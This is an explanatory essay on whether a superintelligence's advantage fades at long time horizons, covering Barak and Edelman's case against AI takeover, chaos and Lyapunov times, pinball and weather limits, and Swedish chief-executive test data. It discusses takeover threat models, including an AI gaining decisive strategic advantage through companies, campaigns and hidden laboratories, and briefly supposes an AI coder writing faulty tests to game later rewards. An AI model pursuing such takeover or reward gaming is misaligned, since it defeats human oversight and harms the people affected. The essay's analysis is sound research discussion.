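# Does superhuman AI's advantage fade over long time horizons?

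## The dispute and the three meanings of "time horizon"

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be far better at long-range strategy, which means choosing actions now for their results years later. Software is already far better than people at arithmetic and chess, but running a company or a country may be a different kind of problem, because success depends on customers, rivals, elections and accidents that nobody foresees in detail.

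Suppose that two firms compete in the same market for ten years. One has a human chief executive who directs AI engineers and listens to AI advisers. The other has AI in every post, including chief executive. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a November 2022 essay by Barak and Edelman, describes this contest without the ten-year limit and argues that the all-AI firm would have at most a slight advantage. Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard who also works at the AI company OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

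Both firms have AI engineers, so any large difference in their performance has to come from the chief executive. Barak and Edelman use "short-term AI" for systems whose goals people can judge by the finished work, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI makes its own strategy and pursues it over years, and nobody can assess that strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. The contest between the firms interests them because it stands in for what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems with their own aims overpower humanity. Humanity would have short-term AI on its side, much as the first firm does, so the comparison that matters is long-term AI against people who have short-term AI.

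### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outcomes far enough ahead are unpredictable.
2. Beyond some point, a better mind predicts those outcomes no better than a simple rule does.
3. Long-term strategy depends on predicting such outcomes.

Conclusion: superior intelligence pays mainly in the short run.

Barak and Edelman focus on the first two premises and largely take premise 3 for granted. Other writers have stated it explicitly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a superintelligence whose cognitive ability is limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that its intelligence becomes much less useful where it cannot make better predictions and use them to plan. Heninger (2023) argues in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* that a player who cannot predict what will happen in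 the game cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

Premise 2 has a strong form and a weak form. Barak and Edelman hold the strong form. They think that once prediction fails, rules of thumb are the best anyone can do, and using them takes only limited skill. AI Impacts, the research group that also published Heninger and Johnson, points out in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that finding the right rules of thumb, and knowing how to use them, may itself be difficult. This is the weak form, in which each further increase in intelligence still helps, but by less. If the strong form is true, a competent human chief executive already forecasts the distant future about as well as anything could, whereas if the weak form is true, the AI chief executive keeps an edge, though a smaller one than its record at chess would suggest.

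This is why people who agree that chaos limits planning can still disagree about the two firms. AI Impacts takes the weak form, and doubts that people with narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could compete effectively with a superintelligence. The difference in skill may be smaller than one would guess, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero.

### Why the far future is hard to predict

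A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until prediction fails. Heninger calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Detailed weather simulations stop being useful for forecasting after about ten days. A chaotic system's Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Prediction is often easy a fraction of one Lyapunov time ahead and usually hopeless dozens of Lyapunov times ahead.

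"Far ahead" therefore means something different for each system. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time is typically under a second for chaotic activity among the brain's neurons. It estimates at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle, which may or may not be chaotic. A one-year forecast is therefore very long for the neurons but very short for the mantle.

Companies and governments are less clear cases than either. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that they use "chaotic" loosely, for systems that are sensitive to their starting conditions and may not meet the formal definition. AI Impacts thinks markets probably contain some chaos, but that this is hard to prove in systems with so many interacting parts. In business and politics, premise 1 therefore rests more on analogy and experience than on proof. The lack of proof doesn't make the premise doubtful,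 since few people would claim to know next decade's bestselling products, but it means nobody can calculate where the limit lies, as one roughly can for pinball.

A forecast can fail because of irreducible uncertainty, which no available knowledge could remove, or reducible uncertainty, which better data or better reasoning would remove. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The exact weather on a given afternoon two months away is irreducibly uncertain, because instruments have finite precision and chaos eventually amplifies thermal noise and quantum effects too small for them to measure. Earthquakes involve both kinds of uncertainty. They are hard to predict partly because it is hard to measure what is happening inside a fault, and better measurements would presumably help. The two kinds feel the same to a forecaster, so people's inability to predict something is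 only weak evidence that a superintelligence could not.

The "simple rule" in premise 2 is a baseline, meaning a rule that any forecaster can use, such as the historical average. For weather, it might be the usual temperature on that date, and for a shop, that next year's sales will equal this year's. Baselines can be fairly good, and historical averages are enough to predict that London will be warmer in July than in January. Premise 2 is therefore compatible with the possibility that people may know a lot about the distant future. It concerns the gap between the best possible forecast and the baseline, which is wide for tomorrow's weather and closes as the date moves further away.

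AI Impacts uses three games to show where greater intelligence can help. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a better mind gains nothing. At chess, the best machine has been stronger than the best person since 1997. At pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back to the flippers. This unpredictability limits planning, but a machine might still outscore a person by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

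### Three kinds of reply

Critics of the argument make three kinds of reply. The first is that a strategist can correct its plan as it goes, so it needs to predict only as far as the next correction. The second is that small short-run advantages can accumulate into decisive power. The third is that people are far from the limits that chaos sets on prediction, so a better mind has a lot of room to improve.

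The reply about correction is an objection to premise 3, based on the engineering distinction between fixed plans and feedback control. A fixed plan, or open-loop control, is a sequence of actions chosen in advance and not revised. Feedback control, or closed-loop control, means measuring the result of each action and correcting the next one. AI Impacts discusses a caricature that shows how fragile a fixed plan can be. An AI confined to a box makes a remark to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of consequences that leads to factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee every link in that chain. Weather control, to the extent that cloud seeding achieves it, uses feedback instead. The operators have to adjust their inputs daily as the uncertainties grow, and they never need a forecast for the whole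 season.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that a capable system asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. If such plans are usually available, premise 3 is false as a general claim, but the objection does not refute it if the important decisions are mostly gambles on the distant future.

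Critics who make the reply about small wins can accept all three premises and still find no reassurance in the conclusion that AI's advantage lies "mainly in the short run." Barak and Edelman expect a world with plenty of conflict, in which every side has advanced technology and no single system dominates the rest. The critics answer that an AI with an edge only in short-run matters, such as engineering or hacking, might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It could do so one win at a time, without foreseeing in the first year what it would do in the tenth.

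The reply about limits disputes where the "some point" of premise 2 falls, but does not dispute premise 1. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument proves too much. If "superintelligence" is replaced with "humans", the same steps would show that people cannot plan either. But people do plan, because the world contains regularities and they have found some of them. The argument's defenders must therefore also claim that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which the mathematics of chaos does not establish.

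### Forecast horizon, goal horizon and task horizon

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "time horizon", which writers use for three different lengths of time. A forecast horizon is how far in the future a predicted event lies. A goal horizon is how far in the future an agent's intended results lie. A task horizon is how long a piece of work takes a skilled person, and researchers use it to measure what AI agents can complete.

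The three often differ. Drafting a clause of a fisheries treaty might take a skilled lawyer an hour, while the clause governs catches for thirty years. How far the lawyer has to see depends on what the clause contains, as these invented cases show:

| Piece of work | Task horizon | Goal horizon | Forecast horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty clause that fixes the annual catch for 30 years | 1 hour | 30 years | 30 years |
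| A treaty clause that resets the catch every year after a count of the fish | 1 hour | 30 years | About 1 year |
| A choice of shares to give the best return next week | A few hours | 1 week | 1 week |
| New payment software for a bank, built to an agreed specification | 1 year | Until delivery | Very little |

Premises 1 and 2 are about the forecast horizon, but the conclusion, as Barak and Edelman apply it to chief executives and to AI systems that seek power, is about the goal horizon. Premise 3 connects the two by assuming that an agent with a thirty-year goal needs something like a thirty-year forecast. That assumption is right for the clause that fixes the catch but wrong for the clause with the yearly count, although the task, the goal and the fish are the same. How often premise 3 holds therefore depends on how many important decisions are like the first clause, hard to revise once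 the results start to come in. Building a nuclear power station seems to be such a decision, while setting the price of a magazine does not.

Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work does not exactly match any of the three horizons. They class a goal as long-term when it requires planning across large scales of time, complexity and number of agents, so a ten-year goal in a simple setting with few agents might not qualify. They count designing a bridge as short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for generations, because engineers can test the design for stability before construction. They care most about whether somebody can check the work when it is finished.

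That test is harder to apply than it looks, because a single project can contain both kinds of work. A reader of the essay objected that science is full of long-term programmes, and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a possible proof, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Other mathematicians could check the finished proof on its merits. Hamilton's choice of direction was much closer to a chief executive's work, since nobody could be sure of its value until someone had carried it through. An AI that took over all of Hamilton's and Perelman's work would therefore be doing some strategy, whether or not anyone had classed it as long-term AI.

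None of the premises refers to the task horizon, but the best-known evidence about AI progress is a measurement of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and plots the results against the date. Early in 2026, Barak wrote on his blog, Windows on Theory, that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially and that METR's graph showed this most visibly. This is compatible with his earlier view, because an AI that spends the equivalent of a year building software to a specification has a long task horizon but a fairly short goal horizon, and software engineering is among the fields where he and Edelman expected AI to surpass people. A rising curve on METR's graph counts against their argument only to the extent that long tasks and long-range strategy require the same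 abilities, such as pursuing an aim for months and noticing in time that an approach has failed.

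## The case that AI's advantage lies in short-term work

Two things would have to be true before AI could take control of the future away from people, according to Barak and Edelman:

1. Somebody builds a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful.

They call these Hypothesis 1 and Hypothesis 2. They use "powerful" to mean far better than everyone alive today across many fields. They assume such systems will exist and accept Hypothesis 1 for the sake of argument. They dispute Hypothesis 2, under which long-term AI would be so much more useful than short-term AI that any country or company without it would fall badly behind.

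A takeover would require Hypothesis 2 to be true because people would have short-term AI of their own. If short-term AI is about as powerful as long-term AI, they could use it to write secure software, design weapons and run factories about as well as a hostile system could.

Barak and Edelman define an agent as having a goal if pursuing that goal is, in retrospect, the simplest explanation of what the agent did. This avoids arguing about whether a machine really wants things. When AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, makes a move, experts often can't explain it, but by the end of the game they can usually see what it was for. Barak and Edelman say a takeover might involve, for example, setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building undetected laboratories.

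They make six claims against Hypothesis 2, and their argument depends mostly on Claim 1, which concerns foresight. Claim 2 is that engineers may be able to take a system with long-term goals and extract parts that are just as useful but have only short-term goals. For example, ideas from AlphaZero helped improve Stockfish, a more conventional chess engine that had overtaken programs like AlphaZero by 2022.

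Barak and Edelman also expect developers to build some powerful systems by training them on short tasks, partly because a reward that arrives only after many steps gives a weak training signal. They doubt that such training would reliably produce long-term goals. Suppose an AI programmer is trained with a reward for each piece of code that passes its tests, and once in use it also writes the tests. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score on that task to get high scores on later ones. But its training rewarded each task separately, so it did not encourage this trade-off. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that short-term training might produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI meant to care about the distant future.

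### Where extra skill pays

Claim 1 is that the returns to information-processing skill diminish as the horizon lengthens. For example, a grocer can easily forecast tomorrow's sales, because the day of the week is a good guide. Sales over the next three months depend on prices, rivals and the weather, so an analyst with good data could do much better than a rule of thumb. Sales in fifteen years depend on things like whether the shop still exists, and the analyst may do little better than a simple guess.

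Barak and Edelman draw this as a curve. The skill needed for a nearly optimal forecast rises with the horizon at first, because events further ahead take more data and reasoning to predict. It falls once the event becomes unpredictable, because a simple rule is then enough. They compare this with advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He advises aspiring forecasters to skip questions where rules of thumb are nearly enough and those where even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance, and to work on the ones in between. Weather forecasting has a similar middle zone of days to weeks, where heavy computation improves the forecast.

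The curve is a sketch (they call it a cartoon), so it doesn't show where the middle zone lies for business or politics. Its location matters a great deal for the two firms. If greater skill keeps helping until about five years ahead, an AI chief executive could be enormously valuable, since few companies plan much further than that. If it stops helping after three months, a human chief executive with good software would be at little disadvantage.

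Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016 put forward an earlier version of this idea, which Sotala discusses in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. They argue that in an unpredictable environment, the number of possibilities a planner faces grows so vastly that, past a certain point, extra intelligence brings only limited benefit unless the planner also has exponentially more resources. Sotala adds that noise builds up over time, and that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. If predicting one more week ahead took ten times as many measurements, a forecaster with a thousand times more data would gain only three weeks.

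Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, which actions best further one's goals, so a limit on prediction is also a limit on intelligence. He accepts that such limits are real but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, because a limit can exist without people being close to it. Barak and Edelman's evidence that people are already close to the limit at long horizons comes from a thought experiment and data on human careers.

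### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

The thought experiment compares two ways a company might use AI for strategy. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends one. It can explain its advice in terms of something people already measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People then make the decision and judge the results.

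An AI chief executive chooses a whole long-term strategy, which might not show progress on any measure along the way. Nobody can briefly explain why the strategy is good, and its benefits arrive only if the company keeps following it, so people have to trust the system blindly. A chess program's queen sacrifice can be similarly hard to explain. The sacrifice may be right because the program has a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, and the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves.

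Chess suits such strategies because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for elaborate trees of moves and countermoves to help much. A plan that depends on twenty independent predictions, each 90% reliable, works out as foreseen only about one time in eight. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust such a system, given how much people already disagree about whether human chief executives are doing well.

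They also consider whether an AI chief executive might have a superhuman gut feeling that it can't explain but that leads to very good decisions. They don't rule this out, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning. They suspect that the gut feelings of great chief executives are often about which measure to put first, such as market share rather than short-term profit. If so, an AI that only advised might still provide much of the value of a superhuman intuition, since a board can understand and act on advice like "put market share first".

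A reader of the essay objected that an AI has to find only one strategy that works and is beyond human comprehension, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That is a fair criticism of their confident title. Claim 1 is about the usual return to skill, so a single exception wouldn't refute it, though one might be all a hostile AI needs.

They still expect AI to surpass people in hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, and people to misuse it for war and manipulation. They don't claim that long-term AI is impossible, or that people could compete without AI of their own. They describe their claims as more likely true than false, and say they wrote more confidently only to be concrete. Claim 1 is that more ability doesn't bring much more foresight at long range, not that ability has a ceiling.

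### The Swedish army tests

If skill at processing information stops helping over long horizons, people who make long-range decisions for a living shouldn't need to be exceptionally good at it. Barak and Edelman look for this pattern in Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every man at about the age of 18. Their figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations.

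The army's cognitive test covered problem solving along with numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and the army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.1 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was 1.9. Men who scored at least 5 then had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their potential as leaders on the same scale. These are the averages for people who held each job in 2011, except that the two test scores cover only men born in those years:

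| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
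| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman class chief executives and politicians as long-horizon jobs, and point out that these jobs pay more even though they seem less cognitively demanding. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average. Yet even the heads of companies with 250 or more employees are, on average, less than one standard deviation above it.

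The scale can't show that someone is three standard deviations above the mean, because the top score of 9 covers the entire top 4%. A group drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, which converts to only about two standard deviations. But Swedish chief executives average well below that too, so the basic observation is sound.

Dal Bó and colleagues interpret the same table as showing that different jobs require different mixtures of abilities. In their view, academics are clever but weak on leadership, while mayors, members of parliament and chief executives are slightly less clever but better at leading. This explanation doesn't involve time horizons. Barak and Edelman's version of the table leaves out the leadership scores, so their readers can't see this alternative.

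Schooling may also explain the doctors' high scores. The doctors averaged 17.1 years of education and the mayors 13.9, and in Sweden years of schooling correlate at 0.51 with the cognitive score. Doctors and lawyers need long academic training to practise, whereas a mayor only has to rise within a party and win an election. The doctors' scores may therefore reflect the requirements for entering medicine more than the demands of a doctor's daily decisions.

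Cognitive scores also rise with responsibility within each kind of career, which is a difficulty for Barak and Edelman's argument. The average score goes from 5.5 for people who stood for a municipal council without winning a seat to 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Among chief executives, it rises with company size. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-range if it involves more time or more people, so by their own criterion the longest-range jobs in each career go to the people with the highest average scores. Their argument could still hold, because large companies and national parties have more candidates to choose from and so might end up with people who have more of every admired trait, whether or not it helps.

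Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study Swedish chief executives. Their data covered about 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The 148 men who ran the largest companies, those with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets, had an average cognitive score of 7.16. Doctors averaged 7.49, engineers 7.11 and lawyers 6.66, so the gap between long-range and short-range jobs nearly disappears at the top of Swedish business. Among people on similar pay, the chief executives score slightly below the doctors, lawyers and engineers.

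Adams and colleagues confirm that large-company chief executives are not a cognitive elite. The median chief executive is in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five are in the top 5%.

### What selection does to averages

Critics reply that averages like these can't show whether a trait matters when success depends on a combination of traits. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends on the sum of nine equally important traits that vary independently, such as intelligence, charisma, stamina and luck. The people whose totals put them in the top 0.1% will usually be only moderately high on each trait.

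Their totals average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The total of nine independent traits has a standard deviation three times (√9) that of a single trait, so these people's totals are about 10.1 single-trait standard deviations above average, or about 1.1 per trait.

Intelligence matters as much as any other factor in the example. Somebody three standard deviations above average in intelligence is about 25 times as likely to reach the top 0.1% as somebody of average intelligence. But such people are rare, and most of them aren't also charismatic, tireless and lucky. A researcher who tested only the intelligence of the people in the top 0.1% would therefore find them slightly less clever than Swedish doctors, and might conclude that intelligence had little to do with their success.

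Real traits are correlated, which weakens the objection somewhat. The Swedish cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34. If every pair of the nine traits correlated that strongly, the top 0.1% would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on each. So selection can explain a large part of the gap between Swedish chief executives and the top 0.1%, but how large depends on how many traits matter and how strongly they correlate.

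The companion study contains some evidence of selection. Besides the cognitive score, Adams and colleagues looked at height and at the psychologists' ratings, which they treat as a measure of noncognitive ability. The median chief executive of a very large company is in the top 17% for cognitive ability, the top 8% for noncognitive ability and the top 26% for height, but in the top 5% for the three combined. More than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination than this median chief executive. Of these men, over 100 times as many were lower-level managers as ran very large companies. Experience, connections and luck presumably account for much of the difference, and the more these factors matter, the lower chief executives' average on any one trait will be.

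AI Impacts also argues that if there is some trade-off between intelligence and other qualities that chief executives need, such as charisma, companies would accept less intelligence to get more of the others. That would produce the Swedish pattern even if intelligence were just as useful for strategy as for medicine.

In a footnote, Barak and Edelman answer a slightly different objection, that companies might all be better off with cleverer chief executives than the ones they hire. They concede this is possible but find it implausible because companies already pay chief executives so much. The argument is that if cleverer people would run companies better, somebody would have noticed and hired them.

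This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks boards are making a mistake, but the selection objection doesn't depend on one. In the nine-trait example, the boards choose perfectly and still end up with people only 1.1 standard deviations above average in intelligence. The footnote also fits badly with the rest of the essay, where Barak and Edelman point out that Steve Jobs did very well at Apple and badly at NeXT, and that people still argue about whether Jack Welch was a success, even with hindsight. If it is that hard to tell who has done the job well, companies may not be able to learn which qualities are worth paying for.

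A better test would be whether cleverer chief executives do better than otherwise similar ones. Adams and colleagues come close to this test, using pay as the measure. Among chief executives with the same noncognitive score and height, one extra standard deviation of cognitive ability is associated with about 13% more pay. They also checked whether very high intelligence stops helping or even becomes a handicap, by splitting the top cognitive band into four groups that each contain about 1% of the population. Except among men with the very lowest scores, pay rises with ability in nearly a straight line, without the flattening towards the top that diminishing returns would produce.

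Pay is an imperfect measure of good strategy, though, and much of the effect arises because cleverer people run bigger companies. Among chief executives who had moved between companies, Adams and colleagues found that the cleverer ones were associated with slightly lower returns on assets. They suspect this is because struggling companies look for abler leaders. The Swedish data on company performance therefore don't show whether intelligence improves long-range decisions.

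### Beyond the human range

Even perfect data on Swedish executives would cover only the human range of ability, and the dispute is about machines far outside it. In the nine-trait example, a candidate who was average in eight traits could still reach the top 0.1% by being about 9.3 standard deviations above average in the ninth. A machine might be that exceptional, though no human is. It could then be a great chief executive if gains in the trait kept improving performance at the same rate even at that level, but Claim 1 is that they do not.

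Barak and Edelman have a separate reason, drawn from the theory of computation, to expect no great leap beyond the human level. Very simple computing devices can solve only some kinds of problem, but a device past a certain threshold is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other device can, given enough time and memory. Past that threshold, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of each part. Barak and Edelman think that people passed a similar threshold long ago, and that individual intelligence has not been what held humanity back since language developed. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he came later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer.

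The analogy with universal computers isn't enough to show that AI's advantage fades over long time horizons. Universality concerns what a machine can compute eventually, but strategic decisions have deadlines. A laptop and a supercomputer are both universal, but only the supercomputer can finish a detailed forecast of tomorrow's weather before tomorrow. The history of science does suggest that a lone genius achieves little without accumulated knowledge, but an AI trained on much of what people have written would start with a lot of it.

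Experienced human strategists might also seem to hit a ceiling because they get too little feedback. Sotala describes research by Shanteau (1992) which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers don't. The difference has a lot to do with feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction over and over and soon learns whether it was right, whereas somebody who sets a ten-year strategy gets one result after ten years. The best human strategists may therefore perform alike because none has had enough practice, in which case an AI that found a way to practise could pull ahead. But an AI learning strategy in the real world would face the same shortage of results.

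Hypothesis 2 could be true even if Claim 1 is partly right. AI Impacts favours the weak form of the argument, in which the marginal benefit of intelligence falls at long horizons but doesn't vanish. The AI chief executive would then keep some lead in ten-year strategy, and a small lead may be enough to win a close contest between firms or countries.

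## How chaos limits prediction for any intelligence

Barak and Edelman's Claim 1 requires an explanation of why more skill should stop improving long-range forecasts. Chaos theory might provide one, because the limits it describes come from physics and apply to any forecaster, however intelligent.

Heninger and Johnson start from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Laplace wrote that if it could also analyse all this data, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson answer that even if the world is deterministic and exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. Knowledge of the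 present is always approximate, because instruments have finite precision, calculations introduce rounding errors and outside forces disturb every system.

They conclude that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would do badly at some tasks, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is simple enough that we can calculate the limit on prediction. Heninger's essay for AI Impacts uses a simplified machine with three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

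Imagine launching the ball twice, at the same speed and in the same direction, but from starting points a tiny distance db apart. The calculation follows the gap between the two paths through one bounce:

1. If the first path is aimed a distance b to the side of the disk's centre, the ball hits the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. The second path hits at a slightly different angle. The difference, dθ, satisfies db = R cos θ dθ.
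2. A ball bounces off a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so it leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line along which it came. The two paths therefore leave the disk with an angle of 2 dθ between them.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L before it reaches another disk. By then the paths are at least 2L dθ apart.
4. Step 1 gives dθ = db / (R cos θ), so the new gap is at least 2L db / (R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db.

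With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. The true growth is faster because the calculation ignores any error in the ball's speed or direction.

If the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error grows to only 0.04 millimetres after 8 bounces, but to 5 millimetres after 11 and 2.4 centimetres after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could miss it completely. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after 8 bounces better than people can, by designing sharper cameras or machining the parts more accurately. He argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

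The exact figure depends on treating an atom's width as the smallest possible error. Heninger justifies this partly by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more precise position means a less certain velocity. But for a steel pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow a position error nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The rough, vibrating surfaces of the ball and disks are a more serious obstacle to precision. Even with an error ten million times smaller, the limit would rise only from about 12 bounces to about 22.

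### The logarithmic rule

The same reasoning applies to any system in which errors grow at a steady exponential rate. Call the initial error ε₀ and the Lyapunov time T. After a time t, the error is:

ε₀ × e^(t/T)

A forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error its user can tolerate, δ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the predictable time:

t = T × ln(δ / ε₀)

In pinball, each bounce multiplies the error by 5, so the Lyapunov time is 1/ln 5, or about 0.62 bounces. If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres and the tolerable error is 2 centimetres, the ball's path can be predicted for 0.62 × ln(200,000,000) bounces, which is just under 12.

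The predictable time grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. Making the error a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000)/ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces, and a second thousandfold improvement adds another 4.3. To double the predictable time from 12 bounces to 24, an engineer would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of 244 million, to a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

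The rule assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works and is uncertain only about its present state. This is nearly true of pinball, where simple geometry determines the ball's path. A forecaster with the wrong theory makes new errors at every step, so a better theory can help even without better measurements. Greater intelligence seems likely to improve the theory more than the measurements, which depend on having the right instruments in the right places.

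### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters are predicting a system with a Lyapunov time of one day. The ordinary forecaster starts with an error of 1/1,000 and the better one with an error of 1/1,000,000. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 1, or 100%, because it is then no better than the baseline. This happens after ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 days for the ordinary forecaster and ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 days for the better one.

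| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.0003% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.002% | 2 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.01% | 15 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.8% | 99 |
| 11 | 100% | 6% | 94 |
| 13 | 100% | 44% | 56 |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On the first day, the better forecaster is a thousand times more accurate, but both forecasts are good enough for almost any purpose. Its practical advantage is largest around day 7, when the ordinary forecast has just become useless and the better one is still nearly perfect. By day 14 the advantage has disappeared. In real systems, errors usually grow more slowly as they approach their maximum, so the advantage would grow and shrink more gradually.

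If the rule is right, a better mind's advantage first grows as the horizon lengthens and then disappears, so it is greatest at middle horizons. Saying only that the advantage fades is therefore slightly misleading. Barak and Edelman drew the same hump-shaped curve by hand, and the rule adds that the hump begins roughly where the weaker forecaster's knowledge runs out and ends where the stronger one's does.

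Anyone who takes comfort from the argument that chaos erodes an AI's advantage should worry if they don't know the Lyapunov time, which is how long errors take to grow about 2.7-fold. If it is one month for some market, a thousandfold better forecaster would have its largest lead at seven months and no lead after fourteen. An AI chief executive would then gain little from foresight in a ten-year contest. If the Lyapunov time is a year, the lead would be largest at seven years, and the AI would predict most of the contest far more accurately than its human rival.

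### What weather forecasting shows

Weather is a good test of the rule because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Heninger and Johnson note that forecast skill has improved roughly linearly over the decades. They guess that this is because forecasters have applied exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder. Under the logarithmic rule, skill would also improve linearly if errors in the starting data had shrunk by a constant percentage each year. The trend supports the rule only loosely, though, because their explanation is about computing power rather than the precision of the data.

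*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the well-known limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. The limit was only an extrapolation from an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. More realistic simulations have since extended the limit slightly. In one set of experiments, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

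In 1969, a model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that weather prediction has a time limit that shrinking the initial error cannot remove. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who keeps shrinking that error keeps gaining time. But the atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to planetary waves, and errors in the smallest motions grow fastest before spreading to larger ones. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this faster growth of smaller errors.

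A made-up example shows why the faster growth of smaller errors sets a final limit on forecasts. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement extends useful forecasts by four days, the next by two, the next by one, and each later improvement by half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches eight days but never reaches it, however precise the measurements become.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a weather model that solves the equations of physics. They ran groups of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by amounts ranging from today's measurement uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. They counted a forecast as useful until the spread within the group reached a quarter of its maximum.

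Each time the initial differences were cut by the same factor, the useful forecast time grew by about the same amount, as the rule predicts, until the differences were about a tenth of today's uncertainty. Below that, the gains shrank, and the useful time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on the threshold for a useful forecast, and all the runs started from the same date in June 2021. But if ICON represents the atmosphere accurately, even a superintelligence with nearly perfect instruments would gain only a limited number of days over today's forecasters.

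### Forecasts from machine learning

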